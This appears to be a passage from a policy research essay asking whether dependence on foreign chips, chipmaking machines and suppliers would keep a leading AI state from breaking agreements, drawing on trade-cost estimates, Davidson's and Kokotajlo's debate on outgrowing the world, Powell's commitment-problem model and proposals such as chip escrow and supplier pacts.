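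Domestic goods also contain imports. A car built in Ohio with a German transmission becomes more expensive when trade stops, and so does everything that firms deliver by car. If materials from other firms make up half the cost of every product, these successive price rises add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or twice the original effect. A loss of 1.4% becomes 2.9%.

Using 2008 data, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimate that losing trade would reduce American income by 1.8% in a model with one industry, 4.4% with many industries, and 8.3% when firms also buy materials from one another.

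Even 8.3% may be too low for the first few years after a sudden end to trade, because workers and machines take time to move to new industries. The formula leaves out these early costs (sensitivity) and measures something close to vulnerability. The estimates of θ also come mostly from ordinary changes in tariffs and freight costs, and nobody has observed a modern rich economy stop trading. The nearest American case is President Jefferson's trade embargo of 1807 to 1809, which the economist Douglas Irwin estimates cost about 5% of national income. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare doubt that it reveals much about the size of the gains from trade today.

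### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost

Some estimates of the cost of losing Taiwan's chips are higher than the formula's figure for losing all trade. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, estimated the worldwide damage if TSMC stopped producing, according to Reuters' *Top US spy says Chinese invasion halting Taiwan chip production would be* (2023). Fortune (2022) reported a rough figure for the United States from the investor Ken Griffin. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, made its own forecast in a confidential 2022 report that Taiwan News describes. For comparison, the Department of Commerce estimated the cost of the 2021 chip shortage, when factories kept running but could not keep up with demand.

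| Event | Estimate by | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip shortage of 2021 | Department of Commerce | $240 billion, about 1% of American income |
| TSMC stops producing | Haines | $600 billion to $1 trillion a year at first, up to about 1% of world income |
| The United States loses Taiwan's chips | Griffin | 5 to 10% of American income |
| The world loses Taiwan's chips | Semiconductor Industry Association | 11% of American output and 16% of China's |

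Haines's range looks low beside the 2021 shortage. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated that companies worldwide lost more than $500 billion in sales that year, and carmakers alone built 7.7 million fewer cars, although no large supplier had shut down. The two highest estimates also have weaknesses. Griffin was guessing at an order of magnitude. The American chipmakers' association had a reason to stress the danger, because chipmakers won large federal subsidies for new factories in 2022.

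ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, calculates that a major disruption of trade with Taiwan would raise the price American firms pay for logic chips, which do calculations, by 59%. If these chips were 1% of a firm's costs, its total costs would rise by only about 0.6%. But that assumes the firm can still get the chips. Taiwan has nearly all the world's capacity for the most complex ones, so for several years buyers could not get enough of them at any price. A carmaker without chips would lose all its sales.

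A loss of 10% in the first year is therefore a high estimate, but one a government could reasonably fear. But if breaking an agreement raised the chance of losing Taiwan's chips by only ten percentage points, C would be 1%.

### How much could AI add?

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by White House economists, lists forecasts of how much AI will raise output. The last column converts each into extra growth per year.

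| Forecast | Rise in output | Extra growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu (2024), United States | 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Goldman Sachs (2023), world | 7% over ten years | 0.7 points |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (2025), world | 1 to 15% over ten years | 0.1 to 1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024), United States | 20 to 45% over ten years | 1.8 to 3.8 points |
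| Hanson (2001), world | Growth of 45% or more every year | Over 40 points |

The forecasts differ mainly in how much work they expect AI to do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplies the share of tasks that AI can profitably do within ten years, about 4.6%, by a cost saving of about 14% on each. This gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%, and extra investment brings the rise in output to around 1%. He relied on studies of AI systems much weaker than those of 2026, so the share of tasks may be out of date. Aldasoro and colleagues get their highest figures by assuming that AI affects every industry. Robin Hanson's number applies only if machines can do all human work. A country could then build workers as it builds factories, and a shortage of people would no longer limit its growth.

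Recent investment data are weak evidence against the lowest forecasts. The Council of Economic Advisers thinks the data seem to rule those forecasts out, because AI investment raised American output at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But spending on data centres adds to output during construction, whether or not their use later raises productivity, and the Council notes that its figure precedes any productivity gain. Acemoglu's forecast concerns what AI will have added after ten years.

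The Council's paper and the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later version in the president's annual economic report, examine whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", after the first, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. But the Council mostly leaves aside AI that could do everything people do, the case where the divergence would be largest.

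These forecasts estimate what AI adds to output, and a leading state would get most of that while keeping its agreements and its trade. If Goldman Sachs is right, the United States might be 7% richer in ten years, and it would gain nothing economically by giving up Taiwan's chips. The forecasts don't measure G, the extra a leading state could get by defecting, for instance by escaping an agreed limit on AI development. No one has a good estimate of G, but in most of the forecasts AI adds too little to output for G to be large.

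### How quickly could growth make up the loss?

Fast growth could still make a rupture easier to bear. A state that loses 10% of its income has to grow by 11% to recover. At 2% a year this takes about five years, and at 30% a year about five months. No large rich economy has grown at close to 30%, but Hanson's rate is higher than that.

| Share of income lost | Recovery at 2% growth | Recovery at 30% growth | Recovery if income doubles every year |
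| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% | 8 or 9 months | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 10% | 5.3 years | 5 months | 2 months |
| Two thirds | 55 years | 4.2 years | 19 months |

A government that expected to regain its old income before the next election would worry much less about losing trade. After five months at 30% annual growth, the state would have regained that income, but it would still be 10% poorer than if it had kept trading, and would remain so until it replaced what it used to import.

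The bigger problem with this arithmetic is that it assumes a rupture leaves growth alone. If AI is the reason the economy grows at 30%, and AI needs foreign chips, then losing the chips slows the growth as well. The next table compares four cases, starting from an income of 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| Years after the rupture | Trade continues | Loses 10%, still grows 30% | Loses 30%, still grows 30% | Loses 10%, growth falls to 10% |
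| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| 1 | 130 | 117 | 91 | 99 |
| 2 | 169 | 152 | 118 | 109 |
| 5 | 371 | 334 | 260 | 145 |

After a year and a half, the state that lost 30% of its income once is better off than the state that lost its chips and 10% of its income. After five years, the state without chips has 39% of the income it would otherwise have had. It would also lose its lead, because a rival that started with an income of 60 and kept growing at 30% a year would overtake it in about two and a half years.

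A leading AI state that expects very fast growth would therefore have little to fear from losing most kinds of trade, but much to fear from losing the few imports its growth depends on. As its growth speeds up, the threat of losing foreign cars, clothes and wine restrains it less, while the threat of losing chipmaking machines restrains it more, because each year of growth given up is worth more. Losing access to the machines stops being a threat once the state can make them at home.

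### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In a Forethought analysis of whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson describes a much larger gain than a few points of growth. A country that produced nearly all of the world's output could dominate the rest without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Rich economies have long grown at roughly constant rates, so a country eight times as large as another stays about eight times as large. Davidson argues that if AI and robots could do all work, including building more robots, a country's growth rate would rise as it grew. He models the growth rate as proportional to output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

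Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and the leader's output is 50% larger. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the follower will take 14 years to reach the leader's present size. The leader stays 14 years ahead as both speed up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the follower's and more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth so much.

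In Davidson's calculation of competing trading blocs, the rest of the world could outgrow the United States by trading without it. By this reasoning, a country has to produce more than half of the world's output before it can stop trading with other countries and still outgrow them.

Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States just over 70% of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds. The comparison is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries, and even at its height Britain had less than a tenth of world output and imported its cotton.

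The forecasts that the Council of Economic Advisers lists are more modest. If AI raised American output by 45% in ten years, the highest of the ten-year forecasts, and did nothing for other countries, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%. To pass half, the United States would need something like Hanson's growth rate, and would have to be the only country growing that fast. If it grew by 45% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would pass half in a little over three years.

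A group of allies could reach a majority of world output sooner than the United States alone. Davidson's figures are about 25% of world output for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. Together they have about 50.5%, barely a majority, and without the European Union they would have about 36%. While the United States needs these partners, it has a strong reason to treat them well, but much less reason to be careful with countries outside the bloc.

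The partners might also hesitate, because if countries with 51% of world output can leave the other 49% behind, countries with a little over half of that 51% could later do the same to their own partners. Davidson raises this objection and replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that its members might use AI to make promises they could not break. Such promises would solve the commitment problem if they worked, but nobody has yet built the technology to make them.

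A leader with a majority of world output could also survive a sudden end to trade. In Davidson's example, the break cuts every country's output to a third, so a leader that had 60% of world output before still has 60% afterwards, and it goes on to outgrow the others. Because it could survive a break, it might never need one, and could instead demand a trade deal that spares everyone the loss but preserves its lead.

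This argument assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the leader's output is 60 and the rest of the world's is 40, and the rest of the world's falls to a third, or 13.3. The leader keeps its majority only if its own output stays above 13.3, which means falling by a factor of less than 4.5. A leader that lost access to ASML, TSMC and the Japanese chemical firms at once might well fall further than that, at least in the industries that drive its growth. But the rest of the world would also fall further if it lost access to the leader's AI systems. Neither Davidson nor anyone else has worked out which side would lose more.

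### Would others copy the leader?

Davidson's main doubt is about technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others through sale, copying, migration or theft. Countries behind the frontier can copy methods that the leading country has to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades.

AI has spread quickly so far. According to Davidson, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another on its answers. Foreign engineers can also take apart a robot or a chip to see how it works.

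To keep its technology from spreading through trade, a leading state would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. When an American firm sells a new machine to a German one, both firms profit, but other German firms then learn from the machine too. The two firms have no reason to count this as a loss to the United States, but the US government does. To prevent it, the government would have to make the country poorer in the short run to get a larger share of world output later.

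The leader would also find it hard to keep production at home, since its AI systems could earn more by directing factories abroad. If a single American company supplied the AI for German factories, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the profit, but if several competed, German manufacturers might keep most of it. Germany could also tax whatever its factories produced.

Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent diffusion, and he does not know whether it would make one. He thinks the most likely form is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the leading state and uses obedient AI systems to run it.

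The American government showed with its brief June 2026 order on Anthropic's models that it can act against its own companies' sales. Blocking diffusion for years across every industry would be far harder, because thousands of companies would lose sales and many would lobby against it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that diffusion might hardly matter. People copy products at human speed, because they have to buy one, take it apart, work out how it was made and set up a production line, which can take a year or more. If AI systems made the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, a year's delay would leave the copiers behind by a century of normal progress, and their product would already be obsolete. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to become rarer, since few people would understand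 the work and AI systems would be easier to keep quiet than an industry's employees.

Davidson answered that other countries would also have capable AI, which should speed up copying a finished product at least as much as inventing one. Kokotajlo had been imagining a leader with AI far beyond human ability and followers without it. He argued that even followers only six months behind would be too slow, because at 100 times the normal speed, six months is worth 50 years of progress. Davidson accepted that this was plausible but replied that software improvements would eventually run out. Followers could then catch up on AI while the leader was still building factories.

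They ended up disagreeing about how fast physical industry can grow. If the leader's robots and factories double every month or two, a six-month lead could take it past half of the world's output. If they double once a year, a follower who catches up after six months has lost little. Most published estimates for early robot factories are closer to a year. Kokotajlo himself put the chance of the fastest version, in which superhuman AI builds microscopic self-copying machines within about three months, at between 5% and 50%.

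Davidson also thought that ASML could refuse a bad deal from the leading AI company, wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers more. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because companies like ASML keep their secrets in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection. Starting again with ASML's suppliers would also take many months, because ASML's own plants took many years of those suppliers' output to build. Davidson's argument is stronger, at least for an AI that works mainly by thinking rather than building.

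Kokotajlo expects a leader to pull away more easily than Davidson does, but even he wrote that a country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He added that an embargo might fail too, depending on how much industry and raw material the leader needed to start its robot economy. A leader would therefore be most exposed to its trading partners just before its own industry took off, and they would have to act together then.

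### Security, status and retaliation

Governments care about more than income. During the Second World War, Britain spent about half of its national income on fighting, far more than any estimate of the gains from trade for a large country. A government that believed a rival was about to gain permanent control over it would accept losing 10% of its national income, and perhaps 50%.

The gains from an AI lead could also be smaller than the income figures suggest, because a country that outgrew the rest of the world might still be unable to coerce several nuclear-armed governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, objected to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both could answer with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied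 that such an enormous economic lead would bring a technological one, which would probably let the leader disable a rival's nuclear forces at some point, though he called this speculative. He also suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed most of the solar system's energy and materials first.

A state may also care more about its rank than its income, and forecasts of output don't measure the value of winning. The Council of Economic Advisers quotes President Trump's promise about the AI race that "America is going to win it". In the chip industry's forecast, losing Taiwan's chips cuts American output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%. Both countries would be much poorer, but the American economy would be about 6% larger relative to China's than before. A government that cared only about staying ahead might count that as a gain.

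Retaliation, by contrast, would add to the losses from defecting. The gains-from-trade formula covers only the goods that stop crossing the border. Foreign governments could also seize American factories, offices and data centres on their soil, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022. They could sell American government debt, sabotage data centres or refuse to extradite hackers. A partner that still trades with the United States would lose too much to consider some of these measures, but after a rupture it would have much less to lose by using them.

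## Would the restraint lapse just when it matters?

A leading AI state that would be badly hurt by losing its foreign suppliers this year may be willing to risk losing them a few years later, once it makes more at home and stands to gain more from its AI lead. Trade would then stop protecting its partners at about the time the state became strong enough to dominate them. Whether this happens depends on how fast C, the loss the state expects from a rupture, falls and how fast G, its gain from defecting, rises.

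### How long the loss stays above the gain

Suppose C halves every h years and G doubles every d years. Each halving of C and each doubling of G cuts the ratio C/G in half. The ratio therefore reaches 1, and the restraint ends, after

t = log₂(C/G) / (1/h + 1/d)

Here log₂(C/G) is the number of times today's ratio must halve to reach 1. If C is now eight times G, it must halve three times. If C halves every two years and G doubles every year, the ratio halves one and a half times a year, so the restraint ends after two years, by which time C has halved and G has quadrupled.

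Other inputs, also invented, give very different dates:

| C/G today | Change in C | Change in G | Restraint ends after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Halves every 2 years | Doubles every year | 2 years |
| 64 | Halves every 2 years | Doubles every year | 4 years |
| 8 | Halves every 10 years | Doubles every year | 2.7 years |
| 8 | Halves every 2 years | Doubles every 5 years | 4.3 years |
| 8 | Halves every 10 years | Doubles every 10 years | 15 years |
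| 8 | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every year | 6 years |

When change is fast, a large margin of safety adds little time. Raising the ratio from 8 to 64 makes the restraint last only two years longer. How long it lasts depends mostly on the faster of the two changes. If G doubles every year, slowing the replacement of imports so that C halves in ten years instead of two adds only about nine months.

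G and its doubling time are the least known inputs, since no one has a good estimate of either. G might also stay small for years and then jump when an AI lead became large enough to disable a rival's defences.

Two historical cases give a rough idea of h, the time C takes to halve. Under the Four-Year Plan, the imported share of Germany's oil fell from about 75% to 63% in three years, and at that pace it would have halved in about twelve years. The United States replaced most of its imported rubber within about two years of agreeing on a formula.

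The import share can mislead in both directions, however. In the earlier example of an input that is very hard to replace, losing half of it reduced output by 39%, and losing a fifth reduced output by 4.4%. A state that went from importing half of the input to importing a fifth would cut its potential loss by a factor of about nine, or more than three halvings. For chipmaking machines, C might hardly fall until a domestic machine worked and then collapse within a year or two, without warning to suppliers who judged the restraint by its past strength.

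The state also might not defect as soon as the restraint ends. Suppose C starts at 8 and G at 1, and both change as in the table's first row. The state would gain about 5 by defecting after three years, and 14 after four. If it could make its bid only once, it might wait for the larger gain. Its good behaviour after the restraint had ended would then look the same as good behaviour caused by the restraint.

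### When partners have reason to act first

Partners who expect their leverage to disappear have a reason to use it early. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large a coming shift in power has to be before two sides stop bargaining, even if neither misjudges the other.

In Powell's model, two sides divide a stream of benefits worth B in total. Either side can use force at any time, which secures it a share of the benefits but destroys some of them. Today, the rising side could secure M₁ by force and the declining side could secure M₂.

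1. To keep the declining side from using force now, the rising side must offer it at least M₂.
2. The rising side can hand over all of this year's benefits. From later years it can credibly promise only what would be left after it took as much as it could by then secure by force, because it would break any more generous promise.
3. If this year's benefits and those leftovers add up to less than M₂, no believable offer is good enough, and the declining side acts now.

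Rearranging the third step gives Powell's condition. The declining side acts early if the rise in what its rival can secure by force is larger than B − M₁ − M₂, which is the surplus that peace creates. (Next year's amounts count for slightly less than this year's.)

The same reasoning can apply to suppliers who might cut off a leading AI state. In the next table, B is 100, "secure" means what each side would end up with after a rupture, and this year's benefits are small enough to ignore. (The numbers are invented.)

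| | Leader can secure now | Suppliers can secure now | Surplus from peace | Leader can secure next year | Shift | What suppliers do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow change | 45 | 35 | 20 | 60 | 15 | Wait, since waiting leaves them 40 |
| Fast change | 45 | 35 | 20 | 75 | 30 | Act, since waiting leaves them 25 |
| Leader has less to lose | 55 | 35 | 10 | 70 | 15 | Act, since waiting leaves them 30 |

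Automation affects both sides of the condition. It makes the shift larger if robots and AI systems let the leader replace its imports quickly. It also makes the surplus smaller, because a leader that already makes more at home loses less in a rupture. The shift is 15 in both the slow change and the last case, but the suppliers act only in the last case, where the surplus has shrunk to 10.

For war between two very patient states, Powell's condition takes a simple form. The declining side attacks if

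Δ × (1 − w) > w

where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of winning and w is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. Lost trade is part of w. If war destroys 20% of the benefits, the rival's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points before the declining side attacks. If the states no longer need each other's goods and w falls to 10%, a rise of just over 11 points is enough.

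The partners' own dependence on AI has the opposite effect. If suppliers came to rely so heavily on the leader's AI services that they could secure only 20 after a rupture, the surplus under fast change would be 35, more than the shift of 30, so they would wait and end up with 25. In this case, dependence would keep the peace by making the suppliers accept worse terms.

A leader can also avoid giving its partners a good moment to act. Powell describes a 1996 model by Fearon in which two states bargain over something that itself brings power, such as territory. As long as power shifts smoothly, the rising state never has to fight, because it never demands so much at once that its rival would do better by refusing. Powell adds that if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, only a large jump in power, such as the loss of a mountain pass that decides the next battle, makes the states fight.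 Taiwan's concessions on chips have so far been gradual, one Arizona factory after another. Each factory weakens Taiwan's position a little, but none has been worth breaking with the United States over.

The condition may not fully apply to supply cutoffs. Force in Powell's model settles the division for good, whereas a cutoff leaves the leader with its installed chips and a strong reason to build its own machines. Suppliers would gain lasting security only if they used the pressure to obtain something durable, such as an agreed limit on the leader's computing power. They may therefore secure much less than 35 by acting.

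The other caution is that large and rapid economic shifts are "exceedingly rare", according to Monteiro and Debs. But the historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote in 1954 that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Leaders may therefore fear such shifts much more often than they happen, and partners could act early on that fear alone.

### Why partners might wait too long

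Most suppliers cannot act alone. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of each stage of AI production with Hirschman's index, which has a maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure.

| Stage | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |
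| Gallium production, by country | About 9,800 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 | 9 |

If South Korea stopped selling memory, the American firm Micron would gain customers and could charge more, although it could not replace all the lost output for years. If Japan withheld wafers, the other large makers would benefit in the same way. Only the countries at the top of the table could cut off a leader without a competitor taking over at least part of the business, and one of them, China, which dominates gallium, is not a US partner. Akimitsu's index for AI models counts firms, which makes the market look open even though several of the largest firms are American and one order from Washington could reach all of those at once.

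Reliance on American protection also discourages suppliers from withholding machines, and the United States can bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Britain and the United States had agreed on a technology partnership that included data centres, and in December 2025 American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. A supplier that threatened to withhold machines would have to expect similar pressure on tariffs, intelligence sharing or military aid.

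Doubt about the pace of AI may be the strongest reason to wait. In the example above, acting now gives the suppliers 35. Waiting gives them 40 if change is slow and 25 if it is fast, so they should act only if they think the chance of fast change is more than one-third. Governments that agreed about everything else could still disagree about that chance, with some putting it at 10% and others at 60%, and those with the lower estimate would refuse to join a cutoff. Evidence could settle the disagreement, but the most important evidence, a leader making its own chipmaking tools, would arrive after the suppliers had lost their leverage.

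Leicht thinks many governments have not yet noticed how little time they may have. An interview with him on the podcast High Variance considers whether middle powers, countries with some industrial or diplomatic weight that do not build leading AI systems, have only a few years to act. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warns that these countries could try to slow AI down once they realise they are losing. The Netherlands might restrict ASML's exports even if this hurt its own economy, which he calls a "desperation move". Countries without a chokepoint could pass strict rules that reduced AI companies' revenue. If Leicht is right, partners may ignore the problem for years and then act abruptly, when a cutoff would protect them least and still cause a great deal of damage.

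### Would the leader always need something else?

The restraint might outlast these calculations, because a state that replaces one foreign input may come to need another. Marciniak argues that control of one bottleneck does not end dependence elsewhere. Leicht extends the point to what AI produces. An AI system might design a cancer drug, but someone has to run the trials and build the plant to make it, and European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at both. As AI makes design cheap, trials and manufacturing would become the scarce stages.

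The two views differ on energy. In the future that Critch and Tsimerman describe, cheap solar power makes trade in energy less necessary. Akimitsu expects renewable power to increase dependence on minerals, because solar cells need refined silicon, wind turbines need copper and rare-earth magnets, and grid batteries need graphite and lithium. China dominates the processing of graphite and rare earths. Both views could be right at different times. A country needs these minerals while it builds its solar farms, but the panels then keep working for decades, whereas an oil-fired power station stops when its fuel runs out.

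Akimitsu also finds that mineral deposits are less concentrated than refining. Gallium has no deposits of its own and is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, which many countries have. A leader could therefore escape this dependence without conquering or persuading anyone by building refineries, which AI and robots could help it do.

A leader's need for many foreign inputs may protect its partners better than its need for any single one. Suppose a leader needs ten foreign inputs and has an 80% chance of replacing each within five years. If the efforts to replace them succeed or fail independently, its chance of replacing all ten is about 11%. But an AI system good enough to replace one input would probably help replace the others, so the true chance is between 11% and 80%.

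Dependence on one last foreign input restrains the leader only if the supplier is willing to withhold it. The Netherlands might stop selling chipmaking machines to a state that attacked it, but it might not do so over a tariff threat to Colombia. As the leader replaces its other imports, the countries that supplied them lose their protection, and the last few suppliers have to choose between defending everyone else and keeping their own good terms with the leader.

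In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, self-sufficiency reinforces itself. Governments sometimes choose to produce at home for the sake of sovereignty even when importing would be cheaper. As their ties weaken, they prepare for war, which raises tensions and prompts further preparations. States could therefore give up trade before automation made doing so cheap. Ahmed and Chorev, by contrast, expect AI itself to frustrate attempts at autonomy.

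The two sides disagree less if dependence first rises, while the leader builds data centres and robot factories, and then falls. Suppose C starts at 8 and doubles over a three-year build-up, while G starts at 1 and doubles every year. After three years C is 16 and G is 8. If C then halves every year while G keeps doubling, the restraint ends six months later.

### Trading data centres for access to AI

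Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which previews a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, reports that controlling chokepoints is becoming a dominant strategy among middle powers that want their own AI. Leicht's earlier essay, *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, advised such countries to contribute something great powers need so much that they cannot exploit the countries' dependence on their AI.

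In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht recommends that countries exchange data centres for access to AI models. American AI companies are short of computing power, so a country could offer them a large data centre within about two years. In return, the companies would sell there any model they sell to American businesses. Leicht would make these deals with companies instead of the American government, because the companies would then lobby Washington to leave their host countries alone.

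The deal would cost the host little if the American companies paid for the buildings, but it might not protect the host. Companies also back out, as OpenAI did from part of its British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. The order of June 2026 is also a worse sign than Leicht suggests, because the government aimed it only at foreigners. Americans lost access to the two Anthropic models too because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones in time. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026). Leicht, speaking while the models were off for everyone, said the order did not breach equal access because Americans had lost them as well.

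Data centres abroad would still give the host country leverage over their owner. Patell and Guest propose creating such leverage deliberately through an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Under their proposal, the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment not to threaten other states' survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

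An escrow of chips could avoid the problem in the timing formula. If the leader always kept a fifth of its chips abroad, the stake would grow with its computing power, so C could rise along with G. If both doubled every year, their ratio would stay at 8 and the restraint would never end.

Patell and Guest see serious difficulties. A stake large enough to deter an aggressive government might be too large for any government to accept. A leader strong enough to threaten other states might also be strong enough to take the chips back, though it would have to do so as it struck, before the host could destroy them. The leader could also stop sending new chips. If its total computing power doubled every year, the chips already abroad would fall from a fifth of the total to a tenth after one year and a twentieth after two. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an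 arrangement today.

### Joint controls by suppliers

The countries that supply the chipmaking industry could instead pledge to respond together if the leader coerced any one of them. Under Copeland's theory of trade expectations, they would also have to promise to keep supplying the leader as long as it behaved well.

If the pledge raised the extra chance of a cutoff after defection from 10% to 50%, C would be five times as large. In the first case of the timing table, this would extend the restraint from 2 years to about 3.5. But Marciniak notes that supply restrictions encourage stockpiling and substitutes over time, and a credible threat of them might do the same. If the leader responded by replacing imports twice as fast, the restraint would last only about 2.7 years, so a difficult alliance would have added about eight months.

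Eight months could still be worth having if partners used them to prepare, but the pledge would cost each of them money. The Dutch, for example, would want the others to share the cost of ASML's lost sales. No common fund exists to compensate firms in chipmaking, but one would make the threat more believable, because a government that expects compensation has less reason to back out.

García-Herrero and Dutta propose that countries outside the United States and China pool what each does well, including a modest amount of shared computing power. The countries could then keep critical services running if the leader withdrew its AI, and negotiate from that position, though García-Herrero and Dutta don't claim this would end the countries' dependence. Europe has strong rules but little production, while Taiwan has the opposite, so they have something to exchange. The European Union's shared supercomputers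 show that states can pool computing power, but García-Herrero and Dutta concede that no existing scheme combines all the parts they want.

Partners who could manage without the leader's AI would find it easier to carry out a threat, which strengthens the restraint. But they would also lose less in a rupture, so peace would create a smaller surplus. By Powell's condition, a smaller shift in power would then be enough to make them act early.

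### Agreements to leave production abroad

Leicht hopes more broadly for a division of labour in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply the machines, factories and testing. Governments could write this into a treaty, under which the United States would promise not to develop its own capacity in certain stages, such as EUV lithography, and its allies would promise to keep supplying them.

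A treaty that kept the leading state dependent on foreign suppliers would address both parts of Powell's condition, since it would slow the shift in power and preserve the surplus from trade. The leading state might accept the treaty to keep its partners from cutting off trade early. It would lose little in ordinary times, because buying from an established supplier is usually cheaper than starting an industry, but it could lose a great deal in a war. An American promise to leave advanced chipmaking in Taiwan would give China more reason to blockade the island, so a workable treaty would have to spread production across several safer countries. The United States is instead promoting chip factories at home.

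The leader could also leave the treaty, and no court could stop it. It would still depend on its partners until it had built what it had promised not to build. In the earlier invented example, replacing a very advanced machine tool takes ten years today and five with AI. Partners would have that time to respond, but they would also have a strong reason to cut supplies on the day the leader gave notice.

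A leader that expected this would prepare in secret. It could finish the design work on its own computers, where inspectors would struggle to detect it. That would save only about six months in the example, because skills, tools and construction take up the rest of the time. It could also stockpile foreign machines before leaving, but ASML would probably notice, because it sells so few of its most advanced machines.
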